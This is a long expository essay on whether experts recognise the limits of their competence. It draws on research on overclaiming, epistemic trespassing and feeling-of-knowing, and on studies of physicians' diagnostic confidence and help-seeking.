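The setting matters too. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, summarizes seven further studies by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning. People were more likely to claim knowledge of fake finance terms, such as "reversed index", when these appeared among well-known ones like "bond" and "debt" than when they appeared among obscure ones like "hurdle rate". Recognizing the real terms led people to infer that they knew about finance, and from there that they probably knew the fake terms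 as well. (How a false sense of familiarity arises in memory is a separate question.)

A cardiologist who sees a patient with lung disease will recognize most of the terms in the case, such as breathlessness, oxygen saturation and fluid on a chest X-ray. If the same inference operates in a clinic, she will conclude from the familiar parts that she understands the rest. A paper on climate modeling would have the opposite effect, because she would recognize almost nothing in it. This fits the suggestion that people notice the limits of their expertise more easily in remote fields than in neighboring ones, although the participants judged terms on a list, not patients.

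### Surer when wrong

In overclaiming studies, people say whether they recognize a term. Han and Dunning instead asked experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment to choose answers to questions and say how confident they were. The experts were less overconfident than the nonexperts in general, and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts. Their resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was about as low as the nonexperts'. In a 2026 Nautilus interview, *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do*, Dunning said his team sees greater confidence among mistaken experts "again and again".

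Experts can be less overconfident than nonexperts overall and yet more confident in their wrong answers. A summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, says the experts' lower overconfidence could be because they got more answers right. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an expert and a nonexpert each answer 100 questions.

| | Expert | Nonexpert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 50 |
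| Average confidence when right | 85% | 70% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 75% | 65% |
| Average confidence overall | 83% | 67.5% |
| Overconfidence | 3 points | 17.5 points |

The expert is nearly free of overconfidence, because someone who is usually right is usually justified in being confident. But the expert's confidence on the 20 questions they miss is ten points higher than the nonexpert's on the 50 they miss. A client should still prefer the expert's advice, but when that advice is bad, the expert's manner will give the client less warning than a nonexpert's would.

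One reason not to read too much into this result is that experts and nonexperts get different questions wrong. Nonexperts make many of their mistakes while knowingly guessing. Experts seldom have to guess, so a larger share of their mistakes come from things they believe. Experts could therefore be surer of their wrong answers on average even if they were just as good as nonexperts at recognizing a guess.

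The other reason is that resolution can never exceed the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula, f × (1 − f), where f is the share of answers that are right. The maximum is therefore 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) for the nonexpert in the table and 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) for the expert. If both had a resolution of 0.02, that would be an eighth of the expert's maximum and about a twelfth of the nonexpert's. Similar resolution can therefore hide a real advantage for the expert, who has fewer errors to detect.

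Neither point fully defends the experts. A person who relies on an expert needs a warning precisely when the expert sincerely believes something false, and Han and Dunning give little reason to expect one.

These findings are consistent with the overclaiming research if experts are better at noticing gaps in their knowledge than at noticing mistakes. A doctor who knows the vocabulary of her specialty can sometimes tell that a term is invented because she would expect to have seen it before. When she chooses a wrong answer, she has no gap to notice, because her knowledge led her to the answer and gave her reasons to believe it.

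All of this research, however, tested experts on questions within their own fields. Han and Dunning, for example, asked climate scientists about the climate and investors about investment. Their results show that experts can be wrong without noticing, but they don't show how either group would respond to questions from the other's field.

### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) discusses experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. With some funding from vitamin C manufacturers, Pauling later promoted huge doses of the vitamin as a treatment for cancer and a cure for the common cold. When studies failed to find these benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless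 science.

Ballantyne's other examples include the biologist Richard Dawkins on religion and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on philosophy. Philosophers also stray outside their expertise. Reviewers complained that Colin McGinn had written a book about disgust without learning what psychologists had discovered about it.

For Ballantyne, an expert must have enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser lacks one or both. Pauling was brilliant at interpreting chemical evidence, but that didn't give him the skills to judge a clinical trial.

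Trespassing is easy to spot when an expert has obviously changed subject. Ballantyne thinks it is much more common on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, paleontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all help explain what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which killed most of the dinosaurs. A paleontologist who answers that question from the fossils alone may be trespassing while believing she has stayed within her own subject. Whether humans have free will is another hybridized question, now that neuroscientists and psychologists have joined philosophers in debating it.

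Ballantyne argues that experts who realize they lack another field's evidence or skills on a question have reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defense. He considers three defenses. They might know that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology. They might have conclusive evidence from their own field. Or their skills might carry over to the other field.

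He thinks these defenses rarely succeed. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge that a field is worthless. If the evidence were conclusive, specialists probably wouldn't still be arguing about the question. Research on the transfer of learning gives little support to the idea that skills carry over easily. In one study, experimenters slipped a trick problem into a set of ordinary arithmetic exercises for middle school students, who had to work out a ship captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats aboard. About three quarters of the students gave a number. They had applied a skill that worked on the other problems, without any warning that it didn't apply to this one.

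A mechanic who has a quick, reliable test for an engine fault doesn't have to run a slower one as well, even though she doesn't know what it would show. An expert might argue that she can rely on her own field's methods in the same way. Ballantyne answers that the mechanic has reason to think the quick test is good enough, whereas an expert who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to think her own methods are not. I think this is correct, but experts can still deny that the question is hybridized. Tyson may well believe that philosophical questions need only the critical thinking he learned as a scientist.

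Ballantyne thinks experts can investigate other fields as much as they like, so long as they hold back from confident opinions. He also thinks most important questions require some trespassing. Experts can make trespassing safer by working with someone from the other field who will test their ideas. He compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land.

Ballantyne's argument is about what experts should do once they realize they are trespassing. He says the realization should set off "a sort of intellectual perimeter alarm". Whether they realize it at all is a question for psychologists, on which Ballantyne, like Regehr, relies on Kruger and Dunning's idea that judging a performance takes the same skills as performing well.

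The evidence that expertise hides its own limits comes mostly from studies of non-experts. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning tested college students on humor, logic and grammar. In some of these tests, students in the bottom quarter scored around the 10th percentile on average but guessed they were around the 60th. Critics say this is largely regression to the mean. If self-ratings are noisy, the worst performers will tend to overrate themselves because they have little room to err in the other direction. Dunning told Nautilus that the standard statistical corrections for this shrink the effect only a little.

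Dunning also discussed a study by critics who statistically separated skill at judging a performance from skill at performing. Once they did, high performers judged no better than low performers. Dunning replies that this supports his theory, because high performers did judge better before the adjustment, and nobody separates the two skills in real life. If he is right, an expert who changes subject would lose her good judgment about her own answers, because that judgment comes from knowing the subject.

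Even so, Pauling had a clue that the students lacked, because he knew that he wasn't a physician. An expert who strays far from her own field can recall what she trained in, so she doesn't have to detect her ignorance by introspection. But other facts about herself may suggest that she is competent. Dunning says that people judge their competence partly by "soft cues", and that during the pandemic some treated a Harvard degree as enough qualification to hold forth on vaccines. He thinks a Nobel Prize makes this tendency much worse.

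### Who draws the borders

The philosopher Jamie Watson thinks that Ballantyne is too suspicious of experts who cross into other fields. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the hematologist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to survive it. The hematologist has done nothing wrong in overruling a cancer specialist about a cancer treatment, because the two doctors share much medical knowledge and she knows more about the patient as a whole. Watson calls such cases "epistemic neighborliness". He would also let a family physician tell patients that vaccines don't cause autism, even though family physicians aren't experts in virology or epidemiology.

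It is hard to count the experts who exceed their competence, because a hematologist who moves into oncology without hesitation may have missed a limit or may still be competent there. Similarly, a cardiologist shares enough knowledge with lung specialists to handle many of their patients correctly, so she would be wrong to doubt herself about all of them. She needs to recognize which lung cases are beyond her, and that is harder than recognizing that a case involves the lungs.

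The economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides where a field's borders lie. The question is awkward for Ballantyne because the obvious candidates are the field's own members, who have an interest in keeping critics out. Astrologers, for example, could accuse astronomers of trespassing. Ballantyne allows outsiders to dismiss a field whose methods don't work, but he warns that they often do so unfairly, and he gives no simple way to tell whether a dismissal is fair.

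For the question of whether experts notice their limits, the boundary of someone's competence depends only on how often the person is right, not on which field the subject belongs to. A physicist who is reliably right about some question in biology is within her competence, whatever biologists think of it. A researcher therefore has to measure accuracy before claiming that an expert has left her competence, and stories about famous scientists rarely include such a measurement.

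The famous cases are also weak evidence of how often experts go wrong outside their fields. People remember Pauling's views on vitamin C because he was so wrong. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many experts gave sound opinions on other subjects and how many declined to comment, but the literature on trespassing doesn't record cases such as a chemist referring a journalist to a physician.

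Some experts also notice that they are leaving their area of competence and continue anyway. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published a book on biology, *What Is Life?* According to Ballantyne, Schrödinger began the preface by acknowledging that people expect scientists not to write about subjects they haven't mastered, then explained why he was doing so. The book later influenced Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Since experts may publish whether or not they recognize their limits, readers may not be able to tell from publication alone which experts do.

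### Experts tested outside their specialty

Very few studies have tested experts outside their specialty. Fewer still have recorded both how sure the experts were and how often they were right, and both are needed to tell whether the experts noticed they had left their competence. One of the closest is Hashem and colleagues' study of subspecialists, who favored diagnoses from their own fields.

Ballantyne also describes a 1991 study by the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg, who gave historians and high school students a set of fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War. Only some of the historians specialized in American history. The specialists did best, but the historians as a group did better than the students, because they examined each witness's perspective and intentions before deciding what to believe. Some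 expertise evidently carries over to a neighboring field, at least when that field uses the same methods. The study measured how well people interpreted the documents, so it doesn't show whether the historians from other fields knew they were at a disadvantage.

In *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017) surveyed people with PhDs and first-year students in history, medicine, physics and psychology at Swedish universities about the extent of their knowledge. In one of their two studies, 141 experts and 194 students estimated how much they knew of everything there is to know in each discipline, including things that nobody has discovered yet. In their own disciplines, the experts put their knowledge at 25.9% on average and the students at 16.2%. In the other three, the experts said 8.3% and the students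 9.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other study, in which people estimated how much they did not know, also found no reliable difference between experts and students outside their own disciplines.

This counts against a simple version of the pessimistic view, in which becoming an expert inflates people's confidence about everything. These researchers had spent about 19 years in their fields on average, and claimed no more knowledge of other disciplines than students starting their degrees. But only about a fifth of the people invited completed the survey, the disciplines were mostly far apart, and Hansson and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's estimate was accurate. The survey also measured how much people think they know about a discipline, not whether they notice when a particular question is beyond them. For example, a physicist who claims to know 5% of history may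 still be overconfident about why Rome fell.

Medical statistics is a more worrying example, because doctors need it to read research in their own specialties. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues report in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* that earlier studies had found clinicians weak in statistics and prone to overconfidence, but that researchers had paid little attention to whether clinicians are aware of what they lack. Statistics is a separate field, but doctors meet it in medical journals, surrounded by familiar medical language, and Atir's participants overclaimed most in that kind of setting.

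The best-known comparison of specialists with outsiders comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked experts about countries they specialized in and countries they did not. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election.

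Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert* that Tetlock found specialists were not significantly more reliable than nonspecialists about the regions they studied. A little knowledge helped, but the benefit of more ran out "disconcertingly quickly". Tetlock saw no reason to think that distinguished political scientists or economists would read an emerging situation better than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*. But Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, stresses that experts, though bad, still did better than others, and that simple algorithms beat both.

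Tetlock found that experts forecast political events about as well outside their specialties as inside them, though people often cite him to show that experts are unreliable outside their fields. In political forecasting, the limit of their competence lay within their own subject. A scholar who has studied Russia for thirty years may know far more than a newspaper reader about how its government works, but hardly any more about what it will do next. She could move from one question to the other in a single sentence, with no change of subject or vocabulary to alert her that she had left her competence.

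## What triggers the feeling of not knowing

The Russia scholar should notice the change from one question to the other, however the question sounds, if the gap in her knowledge triggers the feeling of not knowing. But if unfamiliar words trigger it, she will not notice, because she uses these words every day.

Memory psychologists have argued over explanations of both kinds since the 1960s. They usually study the opposite, the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that one knows an answer one has not yet recalled or cannot recall. When that feeling is weak, people conclude that they don't know. Nearly all the experiments tested students on word lists, arithmetic or general knowledge, so conclusions about experts have to be inferred from them.

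### Hart's procedure

Hart (1965) introduced the standard method in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. A participant tries to answer a question from memory, such as who composed a certain opera. If she can't, she judges how likely she is to recognize the correct answer among several options. She then takes a multiple-choice test, which shows whether she does better on the questions whose answers she felt she knew.

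These feelings were fairly accurate in Hart's two small experiments, which had 22 and 16 participants. Koriat (1993) wrote that later research typically found prediction "above chance, though far from perfect". The test is also imperfect, because people can find the right option by ruling out the others, without having had the answer in memory (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984).

The original procedure also covers only questions for which people can't think of an answer, whereas the cardiologist who mistakes lung disease for heart failure has thought of a wrong one. Later researchers also collected judgments from people who had given a wrong answer, and those results are closer to her situation.

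### Inspecting memory or judging the question

Hart thought the mind has a monitor that can detect whether an answer is in memory even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, compares this to a computer that looks up a file's name in a directory. If the name isn't there, the computer displays "File not found" without searching the files themselves. If human memory worked like this, an expert out of her depth would feel that she didn't know the answer, even when the problem looked familiar. The best evidence for this account was that people's feelings accurately predicted whether they would recognize an answer they couldn't recall, which was hard to explain otherwise.

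In 1987 the psychologist Lynne Reder offered another explanation, cue familiarity, in which people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the cue is. A cue is whatever prompts the memory, such as the words of a question. Its familiarity is a reasonable guide because people usually know more about things they have often come across. Reder asked participants to judge how common certain words were, then put some of those words into general-knowledge questions. Participants more often thought they knew the answers to these questions, but were no better at recalling or recognizing the answers.

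Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested the two explanations against each other. Participants learned pairs of words, then saw the first word of each pair (the cue) and tried to recall the second (the target). Beforehand, they had rated the pleasantness of half the cues, which made those cues more familiar. They also produced some of the targets themselves instead of reading them, which makes words easier to remember.

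Producing the targets improved recall without affecting the feeling of knowing, and rating the cues strengthened the feeling of knowing without affecting recall. If participants had been inspecting their memory for the target, the results should have been reversed. A further experiment with general-knowledge questions was less clear-cut, because exposing participants to the answers also strengthened the feeling.

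Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim followed this up in 1993 with an experiment using two lists of word pairs, described in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001). Someone might learn "table–river" from one list and "table–candle" from the next, and the earlier pair can then make the later one harder to recall. When participants couldn't recall a target (the second word of a pair) from the second list, they still had a stronger feeling of knowing it if its cue (the first word) had also been in the first list. Repeating the targets had no such effect.

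### Familiar sums with unknown answers

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tried to measure the feeling before people had time to retrieve an answer. They gave participants arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some many times so that participants gradually learned the answers. Each time a problem appeared, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. If they chose to retrieve, they had 1.4 seconds to begin answering, which was too little time to calculate. If they chose to calculate, they had 20 seconds.

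Participants usually chose well. But Reder and Ritter also included arithmetic problems in which they had switched the operator, so someone who had practiced 23 × 27 might see 23 + 27. Participants didn't have the answers to the switched problems in memory, but they were as likely to think they did as they were for the original problems. Their feeling of knowing was better predicted by how often they had seen the parts of a problem than by whether they knew the answer.

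This result has another possible explanation. Someone who sees 23 + 27 might mistake it for the practiced problem, 23 × 27, and begin to recall its answer, 621. The feeling would then come from an answer, though the wrong one. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this by showing participants some problems repeatedly but letting them answer only two times in seven. The other times, the screen cleared as soon as they had chosen between retrieving and calculating. Participants therefore became familiar with the problems but mostly not with the answers.

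The 20 participants in the analysis could retrieve the answers to only 9.6% of these problems, compared with 25.9% of the normal ones. But after the same total time looking at a problem, they were equally likely to choose "retrieve" for both kinds. Seeing a question repeatedly made people feel they knew the answer, even when they had rarely worked it out.

However, choosing to retrieve an answer did not always mean that participants firmly believed they knew it. They earned 50 points for a correct, timely retrieval and 5 for a correct calculation. Since they got nearly 90% of calculations right, trying to retrieve earned more points on average whenever the chance of success was above about 9%. The rewards may have made people claim knowledge too readily, but they don't explain why mere exposure to a problem made them do so more often.

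Schunn and colleagues built a computer model that reproduces these choices. It represents numbers, operators, whole problems and answers as connected points, or nodes, in a network. Each node has a base strength B that depends on when the person came across the item:

B = c × Σ tᵢ^(−d)

Here tᵢ is the time since the i-th exposure, and c and d are positive constants. Every exposure adds strength, which fades quickly at first and then slowly. If d were 0.5, an exposure 100 days ago would count a tenth as much as one yesterday. When someone reads a problem, activation spreads from its parts to the node for the whole problem. If that node becomes active enough, the person tries to retrieve the answer. The decision depends on the strength of the problem, not the answer, which is why the model can make the same mistakes as the participants. The effect of familiarity was still present 24 hours later,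 so it isn't just a trace of what people saw a moment ago.

### When something comes to mind

Koriat accepted that people can't inspect their memory directly, but thought familiarity only partly explained the feeling of knowing. In his accessibility account, people try to recall the answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't tell which of the fragments they recall are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling of knowing as much as right ones.

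Koriat describes spending a day at a conference trying to remember the author of a book on thinking. He felt strongly that he knew the name and was sure it contained a W and an N. A friend suggested Wason, which had those letters but was wrong. The author was McKellar, whose name has neither letter. Koriat attributes much of his feeling that he knew McKellar's name to what he remembered about Wason.

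He tested the idea by having people memorize meaningless strings of letters. When they tried to recall a string, their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they came up with, whether the letters were right or wrong. The feeling still predicted whether they would recognize the string, with a correlation of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The number of letters they produced predicted it about as well, at 0.58. What comes to mind is more often right than wrong, which explains how people can predict their own memory fairly well without direct access to it.

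Later research has not settled how much it matters whether the fragments are correct. *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier results on this as inconsistent. In its own study of 26 people, those with more accurate partial knowledge were also more likely to recognize the answer.

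The accessibility account implies that people can feel they know the answer to a question that brings mostly wrong answers to mind. Koriat asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody knew, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% of them recognized it. Another group, asked the same question about the College of William and Mary, offered no answers and correctly felt that they didn't know. The participants knew neither college's location and could have guessed from the same list of states, but they had heard of Yale.

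Koriat and Levy-Sadot explain the contrast by combining the two accounts. Familiarity acts early, by affecting how hard people search their memory. If the subject of a question is unfamiliar, they make little effort to search, so no possible answers come to mind to strengthen their feeling that they know the answer. If the subject is familiar, they search, and whatever they find adds to that feeling.

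To test this, they wrote questions in groups of four, such as these about ballets:

| | Few possible answers | Many possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ballet | Who was the choreographer of *Swan Lake*? | Who composed the music for *Swan Lake*? |
| Unfamiliar ballet | Who was the choreographer of *The Legend of Joseph*? | Who composed the music for *The Legend of Joseph*? |

Most people can name more composers than choreographers, so the questions about composers bring more candidates to mind. The 40 students who took part put their chance of recognizing the answer at 45% when there were many candidates and 38% when there were few, even though having more candidates should logically make people less sure of choosing the right one. This difference came mostly from the familiar subjects. Familiarity had a larger effect. Estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar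 ones, although Koriat and Levy-Sadot had chosen questions of roughly equal difficulty. In a second experiment, the combined effect of familiarity and the number of candidates appeared when students made their judgments after a delay but not when they made them immediately, which is what we would expect if familiarity acts first and the search for candidates takes time.

The students attempted only 12% of the questions and got a quarter of those answers right. They estimated a 77% chance of later picking the correct option when they had given an answer, and a 37% chance when they hadn't. Some may have corrected themselves once they saw the options, but having an answer made them, like the cardiologist with the breathless patient, much more confident than their accuracy justified.

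### Fast and slow "don't know" decisions

A weak feeling of knowing matters in practice if it makes people say "I don't know". In 1981 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey studied how people reach that decision. Sometimes people decide quickly because nothing about the question is familiar. At other times they recognize something relevant and have to examine it before concluding that it doesn't answer the question. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to questions about stories that participants had read.

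Koriat and Levy-Sadot summarize two studies in which researchers made a question more familiar without supplying its answer. People then took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed wrongly that they knew. Lack of familiarity therefore seems to be a quick signal of ignorance in its own right. When a question feels familiar, people can still discover that they don't know the answer, but this takes more work and they fail more often.

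Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues (2013), in *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, measured how familiarity changes the decision to answer. In their first three experiments, 96 Polish students learned word pairs after rating the pleasantness of half the cues. They later tried to recall each target, then tried to pick it out of three options, and could say "don't know" both times. These are the results for picking it out:

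| Experiment | "Don't know", familiar cue | "Don't know", other cue | Answers right, familiar cue | Answers right, other cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 81% | 83% |

Students said "don't know" less often when the cue was familiar, so familiarity affects what people do as well as what they feel. But the change was only four to six percentage points, and it did little harm. Subtracting one set of results from the other suggests that about two thirds of the extra answers were right, compared with the third expected from guessing. The students had studied every pair, so they often had some real memory of an answer they would otherwise have withheld. A specialist who recognizes the terms in a problem but never learned the solution would have less relevant memory to draw on.

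The effect was also weaker when the students had to produce the target themselves. In the first experiment they said "don't know" to 74% of the familiar cues and 78% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor usually has to make a diagnosis without a list of options, so these experiments may overstate how much familiar features alone would change her decision.

A familiar background can strengthen the feeling of knowing. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues, 2016), 42 students learned word pairs shown over photographs of landscapes, buildings and animals. When they later failed to recall a word, a familiar photograph behind the cue word made them more confident that they would recognize the missing one, even if that photograph had accompanied a different pair. Their judgments did not become more accurate. A physician may likewise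 feel more knowledgeable about a case in her own clinic than in an unfamiliar hospital, though this research did not test that.

### An early signal in the brain

Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from participants' scalps. For problems that participants had seen 11 to 20 times, the recordings differed within about 200 milliseconds depending on whether participants went on to retrieve the answer correctly or calculate it. The early response also grew as problems became more familiar, but not consistently in participants who never retrieved an answer correctly and in time.

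Paynter and colleagues think the brain quickly checks how easily it processes a problem and uses the result to decide whether searching memory is worthwhile. If so, some of this screening happens before the person consciously considers the question. *Comparing electrophysiological correlates of judgment of learning and feeling of knowing* (2019) reports similarly early signals in 60 people learning to put names to faces.

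One of Paynter and colleagues' results could support direct access. When participants wrongly chose to retrieve, their brain activity looked much as it did when they chose to calculate. The early signal therefore seemed to be a better predictor than their own choices of whether they could retrieve the answer. But participants averaged fewer than five wrong retrievals each, which is too few to rule out a difference in brain activity. The 11-to-20 range is also wide enough that the problems people retrieved correctly may have been the more familiar ones.

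Researchers also haven't found a clear sign of ignorance in the brain. *Understanding Feeling-of-Knowing in Information Search* (Michalkova, Parra Rodriguez and Moshfeghi, 2024) found no significant difference in brain activity between when people felt they knew something but couldn't recall it and when they said they didn't know it. The paper suggests that both states involve recognizing a gap in one's knowledge.

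### Loud in remote fields, quiet in adjoining ones

If familiarity and accessibility produce the feeling of knowing in experts as they do in students, the feeling of not knowing should be strong in remote fields and weak in adjoining ones. The cardiologist wouldn't search her memory for an answer about climate models because the terms would be strange to her, so she should quickly say "I don't know." The familiar symptoms of lung disease would prompt a search, and if heart failure came to mind, she would be even surer that she understood the case. Climate modeling would be unfamiliar to her, as the College of William and Mary was to the Israeli participants, while lung disease would seem familiar, as Yale did to them.

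This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested specialists on neighboring fields. It would, however, explain why people can be good at deferring questions they would get wrong and still overclaim. Suppose someone answers every question that sounds familiar and defers the rest:

| Type of question | Number | Could answer correctly | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar terms, known substance | 60 | 50 | Answer |
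| Unfamiliar terms | 30 | 3 | Defer |
| Familiar terms, unknown substance | 10 | 1 | Answer |

In this invented example, the person gets 73% of the attempted questions right and would have got only 10% of the deferred ones right, which is excellent self-monitoring for most purposes. But the person also attempts all ten questions where familiar terms keep them from noticing that they don't know the answer, and gets nine wrong.

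The invented terms in overclaiming studies can feel familiar. Hartin and colleagues, who study how children judge their own knowledge, describe a sensible rule for deciding whether one knows a word, which is to say yes only if it feels familiar or if one can confidently think of a meaning. A nonsense word such as "zav" meets neither condition, but someone who knows what "annualized" and "credit" mean may find "annualized credit" familiar and confidently think of a meaning for it.

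A cardiologist reads letters from lung specialists, sees the names of their tests and hears colleagues discuss their patients, but seldom has to settle a difficult lung diagnosis herself. She is in a similar position to Schunn and colleagues' participants, who saw some problems repeatedly but seldom answered them. By the same reasoning, years of contact with a neighboring field could increase an expert's feeling of competence in it much more than their actual competence.

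### Whether experts' feelings work the same way

The evidence from experts is indirect. Hashem, Chi and Friedman found that subspecialists favored diagnoses from their own fields, as one would expect if answers that come easily to mind create confidence. Hansson and colleagues found that researchers claim no more knowledge of other disciplines than students do, which is consistent with a strong feeling of not knowing in remote fields. Neither study tested whether experts have that feeling in an adjoining field.

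Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that knowledgeable people judged whether they knew a term more automatically than others did, and that automatic judgments went with less false familiarity. This seems at first to conflict with the arithmetic experiments, in which familiar parts of a problem gave people quick, false feelings of knowing. If quick judgments always relied on familiar parts, experts should have been the most prone to false familiarity.

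The network model suggests a way to reconcile these findings, though Atir and colleagues didn't test it. A cardiologist has seen the real terms of cardiology thousands of times as whole phrases. A real term would strongly activate its own node, while an invented one would activate only the nodes for its parts, so she could tell them apart at once. A beginner hasn't seen the whole phrases often enough and has to work out whether the term makes sense. In lung medicine, the cardiologist may know many of the parts but fewer of the whole phrases, so her quick judgments should be less reliable there than in cardiology. If that is right, experts' speed and accuracy in recognizing terms from their own fields are weak evidence of how well they would do in neighboring fields.

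Another reason for caution is that diagnosing a patient is not much like recalling a name. Koriat notes that feeling-of-knowing studies mostly ask for a particular name or word, because those are the questions that produce the sense of having the answer somewhere in memory. People asked for the Nile's greatest width may estimate their chance of choosing the right figure, but they are unlikely to feel immediately that they know it. A physician can also learn that her diagnosis of heart failure was wrong when the treatment doesn't help or a scan shows a healthy heart, even if she had no earlier feeling of not knowing.

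A researcher could test whether familiar terms weaken the feeling of not knowing by giving cardiologists the same difficult lung cases in two versions. Both would contain the same clinical information, but the first would use terms cardiologists use daily and the second would use the specialized terms of lung medicine. If familiar terms do weaken the feeling, cardiologists should defer fewer cases in the first version, even if their diagnoses are no more accurate. If they defer equally often in both, their doubts must come from something other than the wording.

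The feeling of not knowing could come from reasoning. Koriat (1995) lists general beliefs about one's own knowledge among the possible bases for the feeling of knowing, with the example "I know very little about South Africa". A cardiologist can similarly reason that she knows little about lungs, even when the details of a case feel familiar. People can also infer their ignorance from what they would expect to know. Someone can be sure of never having shaken hands with a president without searching every memory, because such a meeting would be hard to forget. Likewise, a lung specialist who has never heard of a supposedly common lung disease can reasonably suspect that it doesn't exist, while a cardiologist may assume that she never learned about it.

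This kind of reasoning works well once the cardiologist knows which field the problem belongs to. She will almost certainly recognize that a question about climate models is outside her field, but she has to suspect a lung problem in the breathless patient before she can remind herself how little she knows about lungs.

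## Whether doubt leads experts to hedge, ask for help or refer

A cardiologist who suspects a lung problem still has to act on the suspicion. She can tell the patient she isn't sure, order tests, ask a colleague, or refer the patient to a lung specialist. To study this step, researchers usually give physicians written cases and ask what they would do next. Most of the cases are hard problems within the physicians' own field. Saying they would ask for help also doesn't keep a patient waiting or interrupt a busy colleague.

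### Hard cases and nearly unchanged confidence

In 2013 Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind. They recruited 118 general internists from across the United States through an online community of physicians and gave each one two easier cases and two harder ones. Each case had four stages: history, physical examination, general test results and the decisive test. After each stage the internists listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before they saw the decisive result, they also said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, an informal word with a colleague, a referral or reference materials.

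The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. *Bold and Wrong*, an interview with Meyer and Singh by the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes one of the harder cases, a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, joint pain and shoulders that hurt when he raised his arms. His symptoms sound ordinary, and an internist could easily think of several common explanations for them.

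When internists were more confident, they asked for fewer additional tests. CRICO's introduction says that confident internists also sought fewer consults, but the link Meyer's team published was with tests. When the case was harder, internists asked for more reference materials, but Credentialing Resource Center's *Physicians' diagnostic overconfidence may be harming patients* reports that they were no more likely to want a colleague's view, a second opinion or a referral. Singh told CRICO that physicians failed to seek help when they most needed it.

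That summary is fair for the requests that involve other people. But the requests for extra reference materials suggest that some internists noticed that the harder cases were harder, and chose the only kind of help that nobody else would know about.

The study included only two harder cases, so its results depend heavily on which two were used. The internists got only about 14 of 236 answers right on those cases, too few to show much about whether their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on hard cases. The study mainly tested whether they could tell a hard case from an easy one.

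### Wanting help when wrong, and when right

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) tested 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists at three academic medical centers. Each participant read two- to four-page summaries of nine difficult cases and listed possible diagnoses for each case. The researchers counted a list as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on it. Participants also rated how likely they would be to seek help in reaching a diagnosis, and the researchers used this rating as the measure of confidence.

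*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right about being right?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports that confidence matched correctness in 78% of the students' cases, 63% of the residents' and 64% of the faculty's. The two matched if a participant had the right diagnosis and didn't want help, or had the wrong one and did.

Training appeared to make people worse at judging their own diagnoses. Friedman explained this by saying that the cases were beyond the students' ability and the students knew it. This is a real example of people noticing their limits, but an easy one, because the students were right only about a quarter of the time. A student who asked for help with every case would have been right to ask in about three quarters of them, without being able to tell which cases those were.

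A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (1 − matches expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when people match no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always match. The students' kappa was 0.349, the faculty's 0.285 and the residents' 0.227. All three are low, and most of the students' lead disappears on this measure.

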